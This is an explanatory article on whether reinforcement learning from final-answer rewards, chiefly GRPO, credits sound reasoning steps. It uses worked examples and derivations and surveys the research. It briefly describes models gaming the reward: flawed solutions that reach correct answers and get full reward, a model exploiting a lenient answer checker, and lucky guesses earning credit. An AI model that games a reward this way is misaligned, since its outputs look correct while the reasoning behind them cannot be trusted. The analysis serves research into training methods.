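# Whether rewarding final answers credits sound reasoning steps on average

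## How a language model is trained from final answers alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a way to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check an answer. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one but does not grade the steps leading to it. Training then makes the solutions with right answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to reason soundly or only to arrive at right answers, and much of the disagreement is about a mathematical result on how the training signal treats each step on average.

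The method drew wide attention with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and did not constrain the content of its reasoning. The model also received a reward for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are single numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

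### One training round

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions is called a *policy*. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) applies this term to language models. The situation is the problem plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives once, at the end. An action can also be a whole step, meaning a line or so of working. The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

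Take a small problem. A box is 1 cm wide, 2 cm deep and 3 cm high, and it is full of 1 cm cubes. Someone takes out two cubes. How many are left? The answer is 4. Suppose the model writes these four responses:

| Response | First step | Second step and answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 cubes fill the box | 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 cubes fill the box | 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 | +1 |
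| C | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 cubes fill the box | 6 − 2 = 3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1 × 2 = 2 cubes fill the box | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | −1 |

The checker compares the last number with 4 and ignores everything before it. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an *outcome reward*.

Response B adds the three lengths of the box, which does not count the cubes inside it. It gets the right answer only because 1, 2 and 3 have the same sum and product. A step is *sound* if it follows logically from the problem and the steps before it, and *flawed* otherwise. B contains a flawed step but still receives the full reward of 1, as A does. A response that reaches the right answer despite a flawed step is a *flawed correct solution*. A grading scheme in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) has a category for B's error, "numerical coincidence", and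 others such as the "miracle step", where invalid working suddenly arrives at the correct answer.

Such solutions are common. *FAPO* (2025), which proposes a training method that accounts for them, reports that they made up 20% to 40% of the correct responses from the models it examined, before any reinforcement learning.

A separate problem is that the checker itself can go wrong. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a lenient checker accepted answers outside the box that the instructions asked for, and models gradually stopped boxing their answers. In the cube example, the checker is right about B's answer, and only the working is flawed.

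### From rewards to an update

Training then uses the four rewards to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. A widely used method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model to predict the reward an unfinished response will earn. GRPO drops that model and compares each response's reward with those of the others in its group.

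The comparison yields an *advantage* for each response. In its plain form this is the response's reward minus the expected reward, for which GRPO substitutes the group average. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the cube example, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1 and C and D each get −1. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when the group is split unevenly between right and wrong responses. If one response in eight is right, it gets about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

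The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the parameters so as to raise the model's expected reward. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would mean summing over every response the model might write, so training estimates it from the sampled ones. For each token in each response, the software works out which small change in the parameters would make that token more likely at that place. It multiplies the change by the response's advantage and adds everything up:

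update ∝ sum, over all responses and all their tokens, of advantage × ∇ log π(token | problem and earlier tokens)

Here π is the policy and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the token more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a positive multiplier raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Many implementations also limit how much an update can change the model. The next round then starts with the updated model. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates, each using 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 problems. To speed up training, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time, enough for 16 updates, before sampling again from the updated model.

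The formula gives every token in a response the same advantage. Singh and colleagues point out that a response that starts well and slips at the end is penalized for its good steps as well as its bad one. This happens to response C. Its sound first step is word for word the same as A's, so the +1 from A and the −1 from C cancel exactly, and the step gets no direct push from this group. B's flawed first step, the addition, keeps its +1 and is pushed upward.

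Four other responses could easily have given the opposite result. If C had subtracted correctly, training would have favored the multiplication step. The argument about final-answer rewards is therefore about averages over many samples, so sample size matters. The imprecision is also larger in practice than in a two-line sum. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1's responses to AIME problems average about 23,000 tokens, and all the tokens in a response share a single reward.

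### The value of a step

How much credit a step should get depends on what it contributes. This is usually measured by the *step value*, written Q, which is the probability that the current model reaches a correct answer after taking a given step from a given partial solution. The value depends on the model as well as the step, so it can change as the model changes.

A step's own *advantage* is its value minus the average value of the steps the model might have taken at that point, weighted by how likely the model is to take them. With V for that average,

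advantage of a step = Q − V

Suppose that in the cube problem the model multiplies all three lengths 50% of the time, adds them 30% of the time, and multiplies only two of them 20% of the time. Suppose also that it reaches the right answer 90% of the time after "6 cubes fill the box", however it got the 6, and never after "2 cubes". Then Q is 0.9 for multiplying, 0.9 for adding and 0 for the incomplete product. The average V is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. Multiplying and adding each have an advantage of +0.18, and the incomplete product has an advantage of −0.72.

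GRPO computes none of these figures, only a coarse advantage for each whole response. The mathematical case for outcome rewards rests mainly on the claim that, averaged over many samples, these coarse advantages still give the advantages of individual steps.

### Rewarding the process

The obvious alternative is a *process reward*, which scores individual reasoning steps. Some process rewards score whether a step is sound, so a good grader would pass A's first step and fail B's. Others score how likely the model is to reach a correct answer from that point. Singh and colleagues, for instance, tested a reward that is computed by cutting a response at five points, having the model write several continuations from each cut, and measuring the fraction that end correctly. That fraction estimates the chance of success at the cut, and each stretch of text earns the change in the fraction from its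 start to its end. With the figures above, this kind of reward treats A's first step and B's alike.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process supervision, using grade-school word problems. They found that the two approaches differed less in final-answer accuracy than in the quality of the working. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, extended the comparison to harder problems, using about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. But they compared models that score solutions and did not use reinforcement learning on the model that writes them.

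Even those human labels are not purely about logic. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark the first step that either stated something incorrect or made the correct solution unreachable without undoing that step. The second condition is about whether the solution can still succeed. Lightman and colleagues asked whether a step was correct and reasonable, with a neutral label for ambiguous cases such as a technically valid but poor suggestion. So comparing "outcome" with "process" means little without knowing what the process score measures.

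### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who defend or attack final-answer rewards often argue about one of three questions and then draw a conclusion about another. The questions are whether training credits a step by its effect on the chance of success, whether it credits sound steps more than flawed ones, and whether the model's reasoning becomes sounder as a result.

We can work out whether credit follows the chance of success from gradients and probabilities, without any notion of logic. In the cube example, multiplying and adding both lead to the right answer nine times in ten, so they would gain equally if credit follows the chance of success.

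Whether sound steps get more credit than flawed ones also depends on how often flawed steps lead to right answers, which varies with the problems and the model. For example, a box of 2 by 3 by 4 holds 24 unit cubes, but a model that adds the lengths gets 9. Adding gives the wrong answer for most boxes, so if the training set contains enough of them, adding should get less credit overall than multiplying. The *logical coherence assumption* is the belief that, in general, sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

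Whether a model ends up reasoning more soundly has to be tested by experiment, because a real training run uses limited samples and every update changes parameters used for all problems. The result also depends on how soundness is measured. Uesato and colleagues measured the share of correct answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. A model can improve on the second measure without improving on the first. If its accuracy doubles from 40% to 80% while a quarter of its correct solutions remain flawed, fully sound solutions rise from 30% to 60% of all attempts, but a correct answer is no better a sign of sound working than before.

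Wen and colleagues take the position most favourable to outcome rewards and state it in their title. They argue that, under the logical coherence assumption, GRPO raises the probability of correct reasoning even though it never checks the reasoning. Related work tries to recover step scores from final-answer labels alone, or proves when outcome supervision can do as well as process supervision.

Critics start from response B. *FAPO* warns that rewarding flawed and sound solutions equally reinforces unreliable reasoning patterns, though it also regards flawed solutions as useful stepping stones early in training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that models learn to guess an answer and then verify it because an outcome reward does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it searched for. DeepSeek, the company behind R1,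 has taken up part of this criticism. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that correct answers do not guarantee correct reasoning, and they set out to train a verifier for proofs.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from researchers at Meta, makes a different criticism that leaves soundness aside: a uniform reward ignores which steps contributed to success or failure. It proposes returning to intermediate points and sampling fresh continuations from there. This would estimate each step's effect on success more precisely, but it would not by itself distinguish A's first step from B's.

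## The argument that each step is credited with its expected success

The plain policy gradient gives every token in a response the same final reward. A short proof shows that, averaged over all the responses a model might write, this gradient is exactly what it would be if each token received its own step value instead.

### Deriving the identity

Call the problem x, a whole response y and its reward R, which is 1 or 0. The *prefix* hₜ is the problem plus everything the model has written before token t, and aₜ is the token it writes next. Training tries to raise the success rate J, the expected value of R:

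J = sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × R(y)

Changing the model's parameters changes how likely each response is, but not whether a given response is correct. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

∇J = sum over y of R(y) × ∇π(y | x)

The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π = π × ∇ log π. With that substitution the sum becomes an average over responses drawn from the current model, written E, and sampling can estimate an average:

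∇J = E[ R × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

∇J = E[ sum over t of R × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

This is the formula that puts the final reward on every token. Now take a single position t and do the averaging in two stages. First hold the prefix and the token fixed, and average over everything the model might write afterwards. The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) stays constant, because it depends only on the prefix and the token. Only R varies, and its average is the probability of reaching a correct answer from that point, which is the definition of the step value Q. Then average over prefixes and tokens. Doing the same at every position gives

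∇J = E[ sum over t of Q(hₜ, aₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

So crediting every token with R gives the same average as crediting each token with its own Q. The argument also works for whole steps.

Subtracting a baseline changes nothing as long as the baseline depends only on the prefix. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero:

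sum over a of π(a | h) × ∇ log π(a | h) = sum over a of ∇π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

A baseline b(h) only multiplies this zero. Choosing the average value V as the baseline replaces Q with Q − V, the step's advantage.

GRPO's baseline is the group average, which includes the response's own reward and so breaks the condition slightly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless. In a group of G responses, the reward minus the group average equals (G − 1)/G times the reward minus the average of the *other* responses. For 16 responses the factor is 15/16, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the limit GRPO does as well as an algorithm that knows the true value function.

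The result is much older than language models. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) studied networks that receive one reward at the end of an episode and apply it to every time step. He proved that the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward, even though the method spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times". He also warned that such an algorithm can settle on an inferior action even when its average update favors the best one.

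Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) gave the general form with action values in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They stress that the formula has no term for how changes to the policy affect which states come up. This matters for reasoning because changing an early step also changes which partial solutions the model reaches later. The formula needs no correction for that, since the value of the early step already includes whatever tends to follow it.

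### A worked example

Suppose a model starts a problem with either a sound step or a flawed one, each with probability 0.5. It reaches the right answer with probability 0.8 after the sound step and 0.3 after the flawed one. The model gives each step a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of log π with respect to the sound step's logit is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 when the model takes the sound step and −0.5 when it takes the flawed one.

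| First step | Answer | Share of samples | Reward | Derivative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 0.40 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.200 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0.10 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Flawed | Right | 0.15 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.075 |
| Flawed | Wrong | 0.35 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.125. Using step values instead leaves only two cases to add. The sound step contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.200 and the flawed one contributes 0.5 × 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.075, which again gives a total of 0.125.

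The flawed step earns the full reward in 15% of the samples. Those samples make up 27% of the correct responses, which is within the range that *FAPO* found for flawed correct solutions. With the average success rate of 0.55 as a baseline, the 10% of samples in which the sound step leads to a wrong answer also shift probability toward the flawed step. A quarter of the samples therefore favor the flawed step, but the average update still favors the sound one by 0.125. If the sound step's logit rises by that amount and the flawed step's logit falls by the same amount, the sound step's probability rises from 50% to about 56% and the success rate from 55% to about 58%.

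With two options, the average signal is the product of their probabilities times the difference in their values, here 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3). How closely a real training run approaches this average depends on how many responses it samples.

### When the true rewards belong to individual tokens

In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from a natural complaint about outcome rewards, that the useful work in a response does not all happen at the end. They point out that people can grasp the core of a response after reading 80% of it, so it makes little intuitive sense for every token but the last to earn zero. They suppose instead that each token has its own true reward, which is unknown.

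Their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem states that one reward for the whole response still gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for those unknown token rewards. The condition is that the response's reward is their discounted sum:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the true reward of token t, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is below 1, later rewards count less.

The proof uses the baseline argument again. When tokens have their own rewards, the value of a token counts only the rewards from that token onward. The rewards of earlier tokens depend only on the prefix, so adding them changes nothing on average. Earlier and later rewards add up to the reward of the whole response, which can therefore replace the token's value. He and colleagues conclude that GRPO and similar methods already model rewards at the token level. But they expect better results from methods that estimate a separate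 baseline at each point, and they propose one that samples extra continuations from selected positions.

The theorem's condition rules out using a final-answer reward in place of unknown soundness scores. Suppose every sound step earns 1, every flawed step earns 0, and γ is 1. The reward for a response must then equal its number of sound steps. In the cube problem, response B (flawed addition, correct subtraction) and response C (correct multiplication, flawed subtraction) each have one sound step, yet the answer checker gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0.

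Other token rewards do add up to the checker's result. One choice puts the whole reward on the last token. Another rewards each token by how much it changes the chance of success, with the initial chance added as a constant. All such choices give the same gradient, the one containing Q. The theorem therefore determines where in a response the reward can be placed, but not what it measures. He and colleagues suggest including the correctness of intermediate steps in the response's reward, if someone can detect it.

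### The value-gradient hypothesis

The identity describes an average, and classical theory suggests that estimating this average from whole responses should work badly when responses are long. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) ask why this approach works as well as it does without a critic, a second model that predicts values. They argue that the backward pass, the computation that turns rewards into parameter changes, already carries information about value.

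They mean the *value gradient*, which is how the expected future reward would change if the model's internal state at some point changed slightly. Unlike Q, which is a single number, the value gradient is a direction in the space of internal states. They replace the real model with a smooth approximation in which actions, states and rewards vary continuously and the randomness comes from outside. In that setting, they prove that the signal passed backward to each position equals the value gradient on average.

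Real models choose discrete tokens, and no derivative passes through a random choice. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that most of the signal bypasses the sampled tokens, because attention gives later positions direct access to the internal states of earlier ones. They bound the missing part at each position by a constant times the square root of the policy's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. The bound is small where the next token is nearly certain and loosest where two different steps are similarly likely, which is where credit matters most for reasoning. The errors also accumulate over later tokens.

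The test used 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, saved at different stages of pretraining. Each checkpoint had to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability it gave to the right label. The theory's score for how much a checkpoint should gain from reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gain. Combining that score with the checkpoint's starting reward gave a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward.

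Asadulaev and colleagues call the setup "partially toy-like". Copying one label involves no chain of reasoning, so the experiment gives little evidence about credit across steps. It also does not bear on soundness, since "value" still means expected reward. The identity with Q holds exactly for discrete tokens and rewards of 0 and 1, without any of this machinery.

### Where practical training departs from the identity

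Training code differs from the derivation in several ways, and some of them matter more for step credit than others.

| Departure | Sign of a step's credit | Size | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Same on any one problem; can flip for habits shared across problems | Depends on the problem's difficulty | A transformed success rate |
| Division by response length | Can flip | Larger for short responses | Success weighted toward short responses |
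| Clipping | Can flip once a probability passes the limit | Zero for some tokens | Same, with a limit on movement per batch |
| Stale samples | Can flip if the step's advantage has changed sign | Changes with the model | Step value under an older model |

**Standard deviation.** For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update from one group, leaving length and clipping aside, is exactly

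group standard deviation × (average ∇ log π of right responses − average ∇ log π of wrong responses)

A first step's logit therefore rises when the step is more common among right responses than among wrong ones. In the example, 73% of right responses and 22% of wrong ones begin with the sound step. For a large group, the update to that step's logit is about 0.25, twice the plain gradient's 0.125.

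Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO with large groups follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a problem, instead of the gradient of p. This is because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the reciprocal of the reward's standard deviation. With smaller groups, the expected update is still a positive multiple of the gradient of p, so on a single problem every step keeps the sign of its credit.

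But training uses many problems at once, and the multiple differs between them. With very large groups, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 2.3 times the weight of one it solves half the time. With groups of eight, the ratio is about 1.3 by Bay and Yearick's formula. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, they calculate that the division raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

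The weights can determine whether training strengthens or weakens a habit. Suppose strengthening a habit raises success on the 5% problem at a rate of 0.02 and lowers it on the 50% problem at a rate of 0.03. The weighted sum of these effects is −0.01 with equal weights, so training weakens the habit, but it is about +0.03 with the large-group weights of 4.6 and 2, so training strengthens it.

He and colleagues write that normalization leaves the expected gradient unchanged and roughly rescales the learning rate. Davis and Recht's result contradicts this for training on more than one problem, because normalization gives each problem its own scale. The practical harm is less clear. Davis and Recht note that a sufficiently flexible model would have the same optimum under either target, which is to answer correctly every time, and they see no reason to prefer any target to the plain success rate.

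Many implementations also divide each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which found this division in five open-source implementations of PPO, points out that it reinforces each token more in short correct responses and penalizes each token less in long incorrect ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about GRPO.

This departure is more serious for the identity, because the length of a response depends on what the model writes after the step. The first stage of averaging now gives more weight to short continuations, so it no longer gives Q. In the earlier example, the sound step has a success rate of 0.8 and the flawed step 0.3, with a baseline of 0.55. If responses that begin with the sound step always take 1,000 tokens, its average advantage per token is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. If responses that begin with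 the flawed step take 100 tokens when they are right and 400 when they are wrong, its average is (0.3 × 0.45)/100 − (0.7 × 0.55)/400, or about 0.00039. Training then reinforces the flawed step more than the sound one, although the flawed step succeeds less than half as often.

Those lengths are invented, and the published evidence is about verbosity. In the experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO kept writing longer responses after its reward gains had slowed. Removing both divisions curbed this growth and made incorrect responses much shorter. The resulting method is called Dr. GRPO, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes it as a one-line change.

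GRPO and PPO clip updates based on the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. Once this ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, the token gets no further push in the direction it has already moved. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that clipping can also be ignored when updates are small enough.

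Past the limit, clipping affects samples unevenly. Treat each first step in the example as a single token, and suppose several updates on one batch have raised the sound step's probability from 0.50 to 0.61. Its ratio is now 1.22, and the flawed step's is 0.78. Clipping stops the samples in which the sound step succeeded or the flawed step failed from contributing to the update. The remaining quarter, the misleading samples, push the sound step's probability back down toward the limit. This lasts only until the model writes a new batch, when all the ratios return to 1, so clipping mainly limits how much the model changes in each round of training.

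**Stale samples.** DeepSeek spread each large batch of R1-Zero's responses over 16 updates, so the last update used responses from a model 15 updates old. The probability ratio partly corrects for this. In the version that He and colleagues give, it applies to each token separately and adjusts for how likely the current model is to choose that token. The prefix before the token and the continuation after it still come from the old model, so the update estimates the step's value under the old model. If the model has recently learned to finish an approach that it used to get wrong, this estimate is too low for the step that begins the approach. A ratio for the whole response would correct for everything, but it is a product of thousands of token ratios and can easily become enormous or shrink to almost zero.

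### Credit by expected success

The proof of the identity requires a model with differentiable probabilities, a reward for the finished response, and samples from the current model. It does not require the rewarded steps to be logically sound. If the flawed step in the example succeeded with probability 0.8 and the sound one with probability 0.3, the same arithmetic would give the sound step's logit a gradient of −0.125.

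The values also depend on the model's current abilities. Suppose the model learns to notice its mistake after the flawed step, so its success rate from there rises from 0.3 to 0.7. If the two steps are still equally likely, the signal in favor of the sound step falls from 0.125 to 0.025, even though the other step is just as flawed as before. A sound start to a solution has a value of zero if the model can never complete that solution. Davis and Recht make a related point about whole problems, which is that training on correct answers cannot make progress if nobody can supply a correct answer.

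Outcome rewards thus credit a step, on average, with its expected success under the current model. It does not follow from the identity that sound steps usually succeed more often than flawed ones.

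## The argument that sound reasoning therefore gains over flawed reasoning

If sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, a training signal that follows expected success should favor it. Wen and colleagues formalize this idea as a theorem about GRPO, and also conclude that sound reasoning will make up a steadily growing share of the model's responses. The theorem can be proved in a few lines of algebra, but the further conclusion needs conditions that the theorem does not include.

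### The theorem

Wen and colleagues begin by contrasting language models with programs that learn to play Go. The rules of Go allow only valid moves, so a program can learn from wins and losses alone without learning invalid ones. A language model can write invalid reasoning steps, so it could learn them if it is rewarded only for final answers.

Each response consists of a *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning before the answer, and a final answer. A chain is sound if its logic is accurate and complete, so a single flawed step makes the whole chain flawed. For a given problem and model, let p be the share of chains that are sound, α the share of sound chains that lead to a correct answer, and β the share of flawed chains that do.

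The logical coherence assumption is that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues assume this because they believe pretraining gives a model enough knowledge and logic for correct reasoning to lead to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. They also assume that GRPO samples a large group of responses, so the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards are close to their expected values. The group is assumed to include both right and wrong responses, so the standard deviation is not zero.

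The expected reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Subtracting it from the success rate of each kind of chain gives

α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

β − μ = −p(α − β)

GRPO divides both by the standard deviation σ, which is √(μ(1 − μ)) when the reward is 0 or 1. So if α is greater than β and the model writes both kinds of chain, sound chains have a positive expected advantage and flawed chains have a negative one.

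Suppose 30% of chains are sound, and sound chains succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

| Chain | Answer | Share of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 0.27 | +1.20 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| Flawed | Right | 0.14 | +1.20 |
| Flawed | Wrong | 0.56 | −0.83 |

Flawed chains produce 34% of the right answers, and each of these chains gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as a sound chain with a right answer. But four out of five flawed chains end in a wrong answer, so their average advantage is about −0.43, compared with about +1.00 for sound chains.

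The argument works even when sound chains are rare. If only 1% of the chains were sound and the success rates stayed the same, the average advantage would be +1.71 for sound chains and −0.02 for flawed ones.

### How much the assumption covers

The assumption that α exceeds β almost certainly holds if a sound chain must be accurate and complete. Such a chain already contains the right answer, so the model can go wrong only by miscopying it. α is then close to 1, and the assumption fails only if flawed chains also lead to the right answer practically every time. Under a looser definition, a sound chain may take the right approach but end in an arithmetic error. α is then lower, and whether it exceeds β depends on the model and the problem.

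The strict reading makes the theorem less informative about individual steps. In the cube problem, the model multiplies the three lengths 50% of the time and adds them 30% of the time, and either way it gets the right answer 90% of the time. Suppose its mistakes after "6 cubes" are all wrong subtractions, which are flawed steps. Sound chains then make up 45% of the responses and always succeed. Flawed chains make up the other 55%, and about half of them (27% of all responses) succeed by adding the lengths and subtracting correctly. So α is 1, β is about 0.49, and the theorem applies by a wide margin. Yet multiplying and adding have the same step advantage of +0.18. Flawed chains do worse on average only because of the wrong subtractions and the incomplete products.

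The algebra works for any division of responses into two groups, and only the assumption that α exceeds β connects the theorem to logic. In an earlier version of their paper, Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "flawed" with "long" and "short". If long chains succeed more often, the same theorem shows that GRPO favors length. They offer this as the reason R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and they suggest that the same effect could cause needlessly long reasoning on simple problems.

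Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. A model may keep biases and factual errors from pretraining, and chains that contain them may still end in the right answer. Training could then reinforce the errors. They suspect that this is why R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. In the earlier version of the paper, they add that human feedback, or guidance from another policy's solutions, may be essential for correcting such cases.

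Guessing also narrows the gap between α and β. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a response can earn a large positive advantage by guessing one of the candidate answers, most directly on tasks with a limited set of answers. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. If the model cannot yet solve the question, lucky guesses may be the only responses with a positive advantage.

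### Whether the gap widens

Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to grow during training, because α should rise as reasoning becomes sounder across many problems, and β should fall as the model loses false associations, biases and wrong facts. A wider gap would speed up the shift toward sound chains. In the ideal case, α is 1 and β is 0, so checking the answer is as good as checking the reasoning, and the average advantages in the example become +1.53 for sound chains and −0.65 for flawed ones. As p approaches 1, the advantage of sound chains shrinks to zero and training settles.

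None of this is part of the proof, and there is a reason to expect β to rise instead. An outcome reward favors flawed chains that end in right answers over those that end in wrong ones, so the flawed chains that remain tend to reach right answers more often. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model eventually answered many training problems correctly almost every time, yet typically about 30% of those correct solutions still had flawed reasoning. On such problems, β must have been close to 1.

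### From a positive advantage to a growing share

The last step in Wen and colleagues' argument is that an update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely, so p rises steadily. Whether it does depends on what else the update changes. The success rate on a problem is J = pα + (1 − p)β, and a change in the model's parameters can affect p, α and β. The product rule gives

∇J = (α − β)∇p + p∇α + (1 − p)∇β

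For a large group, the expected GRPO update on a single problem is approximately this gradient divided by σ, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) also derives. The model can therefore improve its success rate by writing more sound chains or by reaching the right answer more often in flawed ones. In the example with 30% sound chains, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.7 points to the success rate, because α − β is 0.7. Raising β by one point also adds 0.7 points, because 70% of the chains are flawed, so the outcome reward does not distinguish between the two changes.

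If α and β stay fixed, only the term with ∇p remains, and a small enough update along it always raises p. This requires all sound chains to have the same success rate, all flawed chains to share another, and training to leave both rates unchanged. If some flawed chains succeed more often than others, training moves probability toward them, which raises β and can lower p. A group of flawed chains that succeeds more often than the sound ones can even displace them while flawed chains still do worse on average.

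The argument also requires that updates from different problems not work against each other. The theorem treats each problem separately, but an update that reinforces adding the lengths of a 1 by 2 by 3 box may also encourage adding on boxes where that gives the wrong answer, and updates from those boxes may discourage adding on the first box. Wen and colleagues note that their theorem explains only the optimization process and does not guarantee that the gains carry over to new problems.

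### Selection among reasoning patterns

A related theory uses only success rates, without dividing reasoning into sound and flawed. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) treat a response as a choice of reasoning pattern, or general way of tackling a problem, followed by an answer. For example, in a number game where the model must make 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7, one pattern is to start with the largest numbers and adjust with smaller ones, and another is to look for a pair that makes 9 directly.

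Chen and colleagues sorted responses to several kinds of problems into patterns, mostly with the help of another language model. To measure how well a pattern worked, they had a model complete the beginning of a response that followed it. After training on final answers, models used the more successful patterns more often. Each pattern's success rate sometimes stayed nearly the same, most clearly in the number game. The theory therefore assumes that these rates are fixed and that training changes only how often the model uses each pattern.

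Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a penalty of strength λ, the best possible policy chooses each pattern in proportion to

starting share × exp(success rate / λ)

They give 0.001 as a typical value of λ. The probability of a pattern that succeeds 61% of the time, relative to one that succeeds 60% of the time, then grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At the optimum, nearly all the probability goes to the most successful pattern, even if it started out rare.

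How quickly training gets there is a separate matter. Chen and colleagues analyze a simplified model with a separate logit for each pattern, no penalty and very small updates. Each logit changes at the rate

pattern's share × (pattern's success rate − overall success rate)

The factor for the pattern's share matters because the model learns little about patterns it rarely tries. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same kind of rule for GRPO with an accurate checker and compares it to natural selection.

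In the fast case, the model's overall success rate is already higher than that of every pattern except the best. Training then raises the best pattern's logit and lowers the logits of all the others. The other patterns' combined share falls below ε in time at most proportional to 1/ε.

In the slow case, the second-best pattern also beats the overall success rate, so training reinforces it too. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the best pattern starts with a share of 5%, the second-best with 70% and another with 25%. Adding success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gives an overall success rate of 0.49 and these changes:

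| Pattern | Share | Success rate | Rate of change of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 0.9 | +0.021 |
| Second-best | 70% | 0.6 | +0.077 |
| Worst | 25% | 0.1 | −0.098 |

A pattern's share grows only if its logit rises faster than the share-weighted average, which is about 0.031 here. The best pattern's logit rises more slowly than that, so its share shrinks at first. The share recovers once the worst pattern has nearly disappeared and the overall success rate has passed 0.6, because training then starts to lower the second-best pattern's logit.

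Now suppose that only the best pattern is sound. Then α is 0.9 and β is about 0.47, so the logical coherence assumption holds by a wide margin. Sound chains have an average advantage of about +0.82, yet their share still falls at the start. A positive average advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that the share of sound chains rises at every step.

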